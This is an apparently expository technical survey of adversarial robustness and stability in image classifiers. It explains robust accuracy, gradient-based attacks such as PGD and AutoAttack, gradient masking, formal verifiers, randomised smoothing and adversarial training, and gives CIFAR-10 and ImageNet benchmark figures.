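# Robustness and dynamical stability of trained neural networks beyond classification accuracy

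## What does test accuracy leave out?

Test accuracy, the usual measure of a trained neural network's quality, leaves out robustness and dynamical stability, which describe how the network responds to small changes. A network is robust if its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, for instance when the brightness of some pixels shifts a little. It is dynamically stable if a small difference in its internal state dies out, rather than growing, as the network computes or acts over many steps. Two networks with identical test accuracy can differ greatly in both properties.

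### A fixed function and its average score

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier the input list holds pixel values and the output list holds one score per class; the class with the highest score is the prediction. Between input and output sit layers. A typical layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a vector of constants $b$, and applies a simple function $\sigma$ to each entry, often $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. The whole network chains its layers together:

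$$\Phi = \Phi_\ell \circ \dots \circ \Phi_1, \qquad \Phi_i(z) = \sigma(A_i z + b_i).$$

After training, a network's weights are fixed, and the network is a mathematical function defined on far more inputs than any dataset contains. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and a network that classifies such images assigns scores to every point in that space, including those no camera has ever produced.

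To judge the function, developers divide their examples before training. They fit the weights on training data, choose settings such as the learning rate on validation data, and hold back the test data until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which the field turns. Test accuracy is the share of these held-out, unmodified examples $(x_i, y_i)$ that the network classifies correctly:

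$$\text{test accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction}(x_i) = y_i].$$

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) explain in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, that test error estimates the error to expect on new data, provided the new data follow the same distribution as the test data. If a network correctly classifies 98% of 10,000 randomly drawn test images, its accuracy on new images from the same source is very likely within 0.3 percentage points of 98%.

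Test accuracy depends only on the network's outputs at the $n$ test points, so someone could change the function everywhere else without changing the score. A fresh sample would reveal the change only if it had an appreciable chance of landing in the altered regions, and a region can have almost no probability and still lie right beside every ordinary example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, offered this as a possible explanation for the errors they had found close to correctly classified images. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line practically never hits although there is one arbitrarily close to every point. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that, for a large family of data distributions, some network classifies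 all training and test data correctly but is unstable, while a robust network of the same architecture exists for the same distribution. A developer cannot tell from a perfect score which of the two training has produced.

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves that no classifier with more than one answer is robust at every point of a connected input space. Suppose a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", and a chain of images links the two, each differing from the last by less than some small amount. If no change of that size ever altered the label, every image in the chain would be labelled "cat", including the one labelled "dog", which is a contradiction. The classifier must therefore have a decision boundary somewhere, and its distance from the inputs that people care about is what matters.

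### Two classifiers with the same score

In a toy problem, the label $y$ is either +1 or −1, and the input has two features, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.01y$, so every input is either (1, 0.01) or (−1, −0.01). Classifier A outputs the sign of $x_1$, and classifier B outputs the sign of $x_2$. Both score 100% on any test set.

Suppose each feature can change by at most 0.1. The first feature of a positive example can fall from 1 to 0.9, which is still positive, so A still classifies it correctly. The second can fall from 0.01 to −0.09, which flips B's answer. The same holds for the negative example with the signs reversed. Under the worst permitted change, A's accuracy stays at 100% and B's drops to zero. If the change to $x_2$ were instead drawn uniformly from the interval between −0.1 and 0.1, B would err 45% of the time.

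A test set of any size would have missed the difference between A and B, because they agree everywhere on the straight line through the two data points, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same sign. They disagree only off that line. B's boundary, the line $x_2 = 0$, is very close to the line of data and almost parallel to it, whereas A's boundary, the line $x_1 = 0$, cuts across it. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes that, in general, adversarial examples arise where a class boundary passes close to the surface on which the sampled data lie.

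Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give an earlier version of the example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, using small square images that each contain one vertical or horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount $a$ in the vertical-line images and darker by $a$ in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels classifies every image correctly without using the line's orientation. For a four-pixel image with $a = 0.05$, shifting each pixel by just over 0.05 flips the classifier's output, and a person would hardly notice the shift. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's orientation is just as accurate, but flipping its output takes a change that visibly turns the line. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that error rate and adversarial robustness are "two distinct properties of a classifier". A classifier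 can also be robust but inaccurate. One that always outputs +1 is unaffected by any perturbation, but it is wrong half the time on balanced data.

### Measuring a change and its effect

Whether a change to an input is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The two most common are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of (0.1, 0.1) has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1 and $\ell_2$ size about 0.14. The gap is much larger for images. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 still has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.1, but its $\ell_2$ size is 2.8. A bounded perturbation is a change whose size, in a stated norm, is at most a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. The norm has to be stated because the same $\varepsilon$ can allow very different changes under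 different norms.

The output margin is the top class score minus the runner-up's. Suppose classifier A scores class +1 as $x_1$ and class −1 as $-x_1$, while classifier B uses $x_2$ in place of $x_1$. At the point (1, 0.01), A's margin is 2 and B's is 0.02. B's small margin seems to reflect how close the point is to its decision boundary, but multiplying B's scores by 100 raises the margin to 2 without changing any prediction. A margin is therefore informative only alongside how quickly the scores change with the input.

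That speed is what the Jacobian records. It is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and near a given input it says how a small change in each input alters each output. Take a function whose Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A change of 0.01 in the first input becomes 0.03 at the output, and the same change in the second input becomes 0.005. All input changes of length 0.01 form a circle, which the matrix turns into an ellipse. The stretching factors along the ellipse's axes, here 3 and 0.5, are the matrix's singular values. The largest one, the spectral norm, bounds how much one application of the matrix can lengthen any vector.

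A Jacobian describes sensitivity only near the point where it is computed. The function $\max(0, 10z - 1)$ is flat for $z$ below 0.1, so its derivative at $z = 0.05$ is zero, yet its output rises to 1.5 when $z$ increases to 0.25. The Lipschitz constant also covers larger changes because it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs; for this function it is 10. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) combines this constant with the margin. If the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, an input change of size $r$ moves each score by at most $Lr$, so it reduces the top score's lead by at most $2Lr$. A margin of $m$ therefore protects the prediction against every change smaller than $m/(2L)$. For A this bound is 0.71, and the true distance to the boundary is 1. For B the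 bound is 0.007, and the true distance is 0.01. Multiplying the scores by 100 no longer helps, because $m$ and $L$ grow by the same factor.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network usually can't be computed, because nobody can check every pair of inputs. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it from above by multiplying the constants of the individual layers, which is valid but often very loose. If one layer triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and triples the second, the product of their spectral norms is 9, but together they stretch every vector by exactly 1.5. A small enough bound guarantees that no small change to the input can greatly change the output, but a large bound doesn't show whether the network is stable.

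### Input, state and weights

So far only the input has changed while the weights stayed fixed, but in a system that runs over time, the state can also change slightly. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers from step to step. A control policy acts on a machine whose position and speed depend on the policy's earlier actions. In both cases, a small difference in state can grow or shrink as the steps repeat. A gap of 0.001 grows to about 14 in a hundred steps if each step multiplies it by 1.1, and nearly vanishes if each step multiplies it by 0.9. Eigenvalues and Lyapunov exponents measure these rates. Growth does not always change the output. For example, if the state starts at 1 in one run and 1.001 in another and grows by 10% per step, a readout that reports only its sign gives the same result in both.

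The distinction between input and state depends partly on viewpoint. Many image classifiers use layers of the form $z + \sigma(Az + b)$, which add a correction to what they receive. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that this resembles the standard way of simulating a system that changes over time, with each layer corresponding to one time step. On that view, the image is the starting state, so altering the image alters the starting state.

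Finally, the weights themselves can shift, for instance when an engineer stores them with fewer digits. Classifier B predicts the sign of $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with weights (0, 1). Changing $w_1$ from 0 to −0.02 turns the score at (1, 0.01) from 0.01 into −0.01, and B then misclassifies every point. Lowering $w_1$ by 0.02 in A, whose weights are (1, 0), changes none of its predictions. Fragility to weight changes is distinct from fragility to input changes. With weights (0, 100), B makes the same predictions and is just as easy to fool through its input, but $w_1$ must fall below −1 before any prediction changes.

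Researchers use "robust" and "stable" for all of this and more. Szegedy and colleagues used "stability" when discussing changes to inputs. Ehrhardt and colleagues call a network stable if it has a finite Lipschitz constant, and they separately apply the word to training that avoids vanishing gradients. *Deep lifts* (2026) defines one kind of stability for disturbances to inputs and layers and another for disturbances to weights, then derives the second from the first. In statistics, "stable" often describes a learning procedure whose result barely changes when one training example changes. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) studies stability in this sense. The meaning of "robustness" varies at least as much. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't define robustness precisely. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi,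 Prunkl and colleagues (2025) collect usages that range from insensitivity to errors in a model's parameters to plain performance on held-out test data. They propose asking in each case what should stay the same, and under which changes.

From here on, we use *robustness*, without a qualifier, to mean that a network with fixed weights keeps predicting the correct class under every input perturbation within a stated budget. *Dynamical stability* means that small differences in the system's state die out, or at least don't grow, as it runs. Where a source uses "robustness" for sensitivity to changes in the weights, we write "sensitivity to changes in the weights" instead.

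### How the question arose

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before deep learning became dominant. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces these attacks to 2004, when the targets were linear spam filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used gradients to find inputs that evade a trained classifier. At the end of 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image networks misclassify pictures after changes too faint to see. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone deliberately changes within a budget to make the network err. The finding unsettled people because these networks generalised so well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that linear classifiers have the same weakness, and concluded that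 classifiers with excellent test scores may not have learned the concepts that determine the correct label. Classifier B is an extreme case of this.

Sengupta and Friston (2018) also questioned accuracy as a sufficient measure, in their case for recurrent networks. *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?* argues that an accurate recurrent network is not necessarily stable, and that accuracy, stability and robustness are separate criteria. It calls a network robust if tiny changes to the weight matrix leave the network's dynamics much the same, whereas work on adversarial images uses the word for resistance to small changes in the input.

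## How is robustness to a bounded input change defined and measured?

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test examples that it classifies correctly under every change within a budget $\varepsilon$. With $f(x)$ for the class that the network predicts on input $x$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

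For images, the changed pixels must also stay in the valid range, usually 0 to 1. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula gives test accuracy, and its value cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows.

The minimal adversarial distance describes one example at a time. It is the size of the smallest change that makes the network err:

$$d(x,y) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

If the network already misclassifies $x$, the distance is zero. An example counts towards robust accuracy exactly when its distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the distances for all examples determine the robust accuracy at every budget.

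Nobody can try every permitted change to a deep network's input, so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack is a program that searches for a harmful change. Finding one shows that the example is not robust, but a failed search may have missed one, so the share of examples on which the attack fails is an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no harmful change exists within some radius. The proof attempt can fail even when the example is robust, so the certified share is a lower bound.

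The two estimates are occasionally almost equal. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes a small network with a test accuracy of 44.73% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and under the leaderboard's rules each number can change by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. A proof establishes that the network's robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and an attack establishes that it is at most 32.64%, a far narrower gap than for most networks.

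### A radius from the margin

The simplest certificate requires only the margin $m$ and the Lipschitz constant $L$. The first section gave the safe radius $m/(2L)$, which assumes that an input change of size $r$ can lower the top score by $Lr$ and raise the runner-up by $Lr$ at the same time. If $L$ limits the movement of the whole score vector, the two scores cannot both move that far at once, so the safe radius is larger.

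Let $z(x)$ be the vector of scores and $y$ the predicted class. The lead over a rival class $j$ is $z_y - z_j$, which is the dot product of $z$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an input change $\delta$ therefore alters the lead by at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

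The class can change only if some lead, which starts at $m$ or more, falls to zero. No change smaller than

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can do that. In the first section's toy problem, classifier A has $m = 2$ and $L = \sqrt{2}$, which gives $R = 1$, its true distance. For B the formula gives 0.01, which is also exact.

Deep networks rarely get such a good certificate. $L$ depends on the steepest point in the whole input space, which may be far from the image in question, and the usual way of bounding $L$, multiplying the layers' constants, loosens the bound further. Some engineers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1. The product is then also at most 1, and a single run of the network gives both the prediction and its certified radius.

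*LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks of this kind on CIFAR-10. AOL Large, an earlier design with 136 million parameters, classifies 71.6% of the unmodified images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255, or about 0.42. The newer LipNeXt networks have higher test accuracy and higher certified accuracy at smaller budgets, but not at 108/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the approach, reports that doubling the training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

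### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks are designed to raise the network's loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class and $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the probability of class $i$ computed from the scores $z$. The attacker uses the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input to estimate how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss.

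The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, takes one step. Near $x$, the loss is approximately

$$\text{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \text{loss}(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

If each $\delta_i$ must lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, each term is largest at $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$. The attack therefore outputs

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g).$$

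On classifier B's positive example (1, 0.01), the loss falls as $x_2$ rises and does not depend on $x_1$. With a budget of 0.1, the attack therefore leaves $x_1$ unchanged and lowers $x_2$ to −0.09, which causes B to misclassify the example.

A network's loss surface curves, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to what happens a full $\varepsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

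$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla\text{loss}(x^{(k)}))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $P$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. The attacker starts either at the original image or at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it.

PGD's fixed step size $\eta$ is a weakness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that the outcome depends heavily on $\eta$ and that the loss often levels off after a few steps, so a thousand iterations may achieve little more than a few dozen. The paper introduces Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and carries over part of each previous step as momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss,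 or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" is another word for scores). It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
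3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and moves the image towards it. It also tries nine targets.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes, queries the network up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because those with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the defence's own paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies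 AutoAttack to 1,024 validation examples per network.

### Gradient masking

Many of the inflated robustness figures came from gradient masking, in which the gradient is zero or misleading even though small, harmful changes to the input exist. An attack that relies on the gradient then fails to find those changes, so the network appears more robust than it is.

Large scores are enough to cause this. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

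$$\nabla\text{loss} = -(1-p_y)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\nabla z_i .$$

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the lead to 200 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-87}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Both terms of the loss gradient are then zero, so PGD does not change the image. The network is still just as easy to fool, because multiplying the scores does not move the decision boundary.

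One CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 81.30% shows the size of the effect. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, which would make it look almost immune. The full AutoAttack suite reduced it to 40.22%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, ordinary PGD on the same loss began to work. The difference of logits ratio avoids the problem by construction:

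$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. The targeted version replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class and adjusts the denominator.

AutoAttack can also be too weak. A network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. The boundary attack found no adversarial example for it. Square Attack alone cut its accuracy to 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack suite cut it to 18.50%. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, after an evaluation that restarted Square Attack 30 times.

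The leaderboard's second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 has the same problem on a smaller scale. MeanSparse modifies an existing network by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, the modified network has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.57 points over the original's 73.71%. A stronger attack replaces the added operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, but leaves the network's predictions unchanged. It lowers the modified network's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original's. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% its original network had scored.

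Networks that use random numbers in their predictions are also harder to test because each gradient is a noisy sample. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many samples. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and reduced one randomised defence's robust accuracy from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) describes a more recent case in which defences that clean up images with a diffusion model failed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

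Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. Unlike the leaderboard's top entries, the network did not use adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples. Besides the randomised version of AutoAttack with 20 samples, they ran Square Attack, transferred adversarial examples from another network, and raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100. Such checks often reveal gradient masking, for instance when an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does. Passing them makes masking less likely, but 76.63% is still an upper estimate of the network's robust accuracy.

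### Proving that no harmful change exists

Verifiers, programs that prove properties of a given network, work with whole sets of inputs. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain the basic method in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. The verifier starts with the range of values that each input can take and computes, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that is guaranteed to contain its value. If the correct class has the highest score for all values in the output ranges, no input change within the bound can alter the prediction.

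Consider a network with one input $x$, originally 0, and a budget of 1, so that $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and the correct class leads its only rival by

$$1.5 - \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x).$$

One of the two neurons is always zero, so the lead never drops below 0.5 and the prediction is safe. A verifier that uses only each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, can't prove this. It treats the neurons as if both could equal 1 at once, so it subtracts 1 twice and gets a lower bound of −0.5.

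Branch and bound fixes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, the second neuron is zero and the lead is at least 0.5. If $x \le 0$, the first neuron is zero and the same bound holds. Linear bound propagation fixes the proof without a split. Between −1 and 1, the line $(x+1)/2$ lies on or above $\max(0,x)$, and the line $(1-x)/2$ lies on or above $\max(0,-x)$. The two lines always add up to 1, so the lead is at least 0.5.

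Larger networks usually need both straight-line bounds and splitting into cases. The lines are loose wherever a neuron's input range straddles zero, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Resolving $k$ such neurons by splitting alone can take $2^k$ cases. The strongest verifiers therefore tighten the lines first and split only where the proof still fails. α,β-CROWN, which works this way on graphics processors, won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it solved 2,575 problems in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it solved 3,164 the next year, on a changed set of problems.

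The 2026 report also gives results for six networks trained to be easy to certify. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. All input-change budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

| Data and budget | Network | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
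| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy counts an unfinished proof as a failure, which makes some comparisons inconclusive. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower network's. But if every image with an unfinished proof turned out to be robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61%, against at most 72.62% for the narrower network, so the wide network may be more robust.

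At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is less than half of the 73.71% that the leaderboard's top network keeps under attack. These are different networks, so the gap does not measure how loose the proofs are. Training a network to be verifiable lowers its test accuracy, and the networks that do best under attack are much larger. Transformers are even harder to verify: the competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the budget is 1/255.

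Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an early prototype. Talluri notes that a test suite with deliberately hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Even when a verifier's logic is sound, a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the network running on a chip, because the chip rounds intermediate results. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that caused a network to make errors on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded differently.

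### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing sidesteps the network's internals. It builds a new classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent class. If that class has probability $p_A$ under the noise, above one half, the new classifier's prediction cannot change within the $\ell_2$ radius

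$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 = 1.16$.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise cloud. The original network might assign the top class to a region of any shape, as long as the region has probability $p_A$ under the unshifted noise. Of all such regions, the one that loses most from the move is a half-space with a flat edge perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability after the move is

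$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Nothing in the argument depends on the network's size or architecture.

Because $p_A$ is unknown, the certificate uses a statistical lower bound. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when $\sigma = 0.5$. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. The choice of norm also matters. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 guarantees safety against changes of only 0.021 per value, or about 5/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.16. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large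 budgets.

### Random noise and worst-case changes

Testing a network on noisy inputs is much easier than attacking or certifying it, but can give a very different result. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights that are each either 0.01 or −0.01. It outputs one class for a positive score and the other for a negative score, and its score on a certain input is 1.

An attacker can shift every input against the sign of its weight. A shift of $\varepsilon$ per input lowers the score by

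$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \varepsilon = 30.72\,\varepsilon,$$

so 0.033 per input is enough to flip the answer. Independent random noise mostly cancels itself out. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$ per input, the score varies with a standard deviation of

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \times \sigma \approx 0.554\,\sigma .$$

For the answer to flip 16% of the time, this must equal 1, which requires $\sigma \approx 1.8$. That is nearly twice the full range of a pixel and $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the worst-case shift. This factor grows with the number of inputs, so the gap can be even larger for high-resolution images.

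One can still calculate the worst case from results under noise, with the right conversion. For a linear classifier, the smoothing formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary from how often noise flips the prediction. It is misleading, however, to read a low error rate under noise as robust accuracy.

Levene and Harris (2026) measure resistance to noise for its own sake in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. Their method treats the network as a black box: it needs only inputs and outputs. They add Gaussian noise to the test data, compute the mean squared error, and repeat the process many times. The result is the smallest error level $\theta$ that the network stays within in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the draws,

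$$\rho(\sigma,\alpha) = \min\{\theta : P(\text{MSE}_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 1-\alpha\},$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ in their experiments. They scale the noise to each feature's own spread, leave categories such as sex unchanged, and use a squared error on the predicted probabilities for classification. Dividing $\rho$ by the error without noise and plotting it against $\sigma$ gives a robustness curve.

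Levene and Harris tested small networks on five data sets, raising the noise level $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With noise on every numeric feature, the error curve reached twice its noise-free value at $\sigma = 0.05$ for cancer death rates, 0.07 for flu vaccination rates, 0.15 for handwritten digits and 0.30 for breast cancer diagnosis. For heart disease it stayed just below double even at $\sigma = 1$. The cancer death and flu vaccination tasks were regression problems with 31 data points each, and for these they trained and tested the network on the same data.

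Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index, which nearly reverses the order. Cancer death rates score as the most robust, at 0.99 out of 1, although their error doubled first. This happens because the index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, then compares how early each one rises relative to its own maximum. The fitted curve for cancer death rates levels off at 242 times the noise-free error and the one for heart disease at about 2.2 times, but the rescaling removes that difference. The unscaled curves are therefore the better guide to how much noise a network tolerates.

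## How far does robust accuracy fall below test accuracy?

With ordinary training, robust accuracy falls to zero. RobustBench includes one ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, an image classifier with depth 28 and relative width 10, as a reference point. It correctly classifies 94.78% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, but AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for each of those images at a budget of 8/255. The result is the same on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's software package, that an ordinary ResNet-50 has a test accuracy of 76.52% on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at a budget of 4/255.

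### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely used remedy. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

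Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with an attack. Each step runs PGD against the current weights, usually for ten iterations, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Because the weights have changed, the next step needs new adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), an adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The paper measures computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of running the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to compute the output and two to compute the gradient for the weights. The adversarial step takes 27. The ten PGD iterations take 20, the attack needs one more for the network's output on the unmodified image, and the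 remaining six go into computing the loss on both versions of the image and its gradient. The ninefold figure doesn't include the larger networks and data sets that adversarial training also needs.

Training against a single-step gradient attack takes less computation than training against a multi-step one, but the network sometimes learns to resist only the single-step attack. Its robust accuracy then collapses while its test accuracy stays high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10. At perturbation budgets above 8/255, two of them produced networks with 0.00% robust accuracy.

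Most of the leading CIFAR-10 networks use a variant called TRADES. Its loss has one term for errors on the unmodified image and another, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, for the difference between the network's outputs on the unmodified and attacked images. A larger $\beta$ should increase robustness and reduce test accuracy, but it can reduce both. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, test accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.22% to 70.69%.

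### The best results so far

In 2018, Madry and colleagues published the multi-step version of adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network has a test accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. By April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard had reached 93.68% test accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The table compares the leaders with ordinary networks and with Wu and colleagues' 2025 vision transformers, which are not in the April 2026 standings. The ImageNet figures come from a copy of the package stored in May 2026.

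| Data and budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Network | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | leaderboard's first | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | leaderboard's first | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 38.38 |
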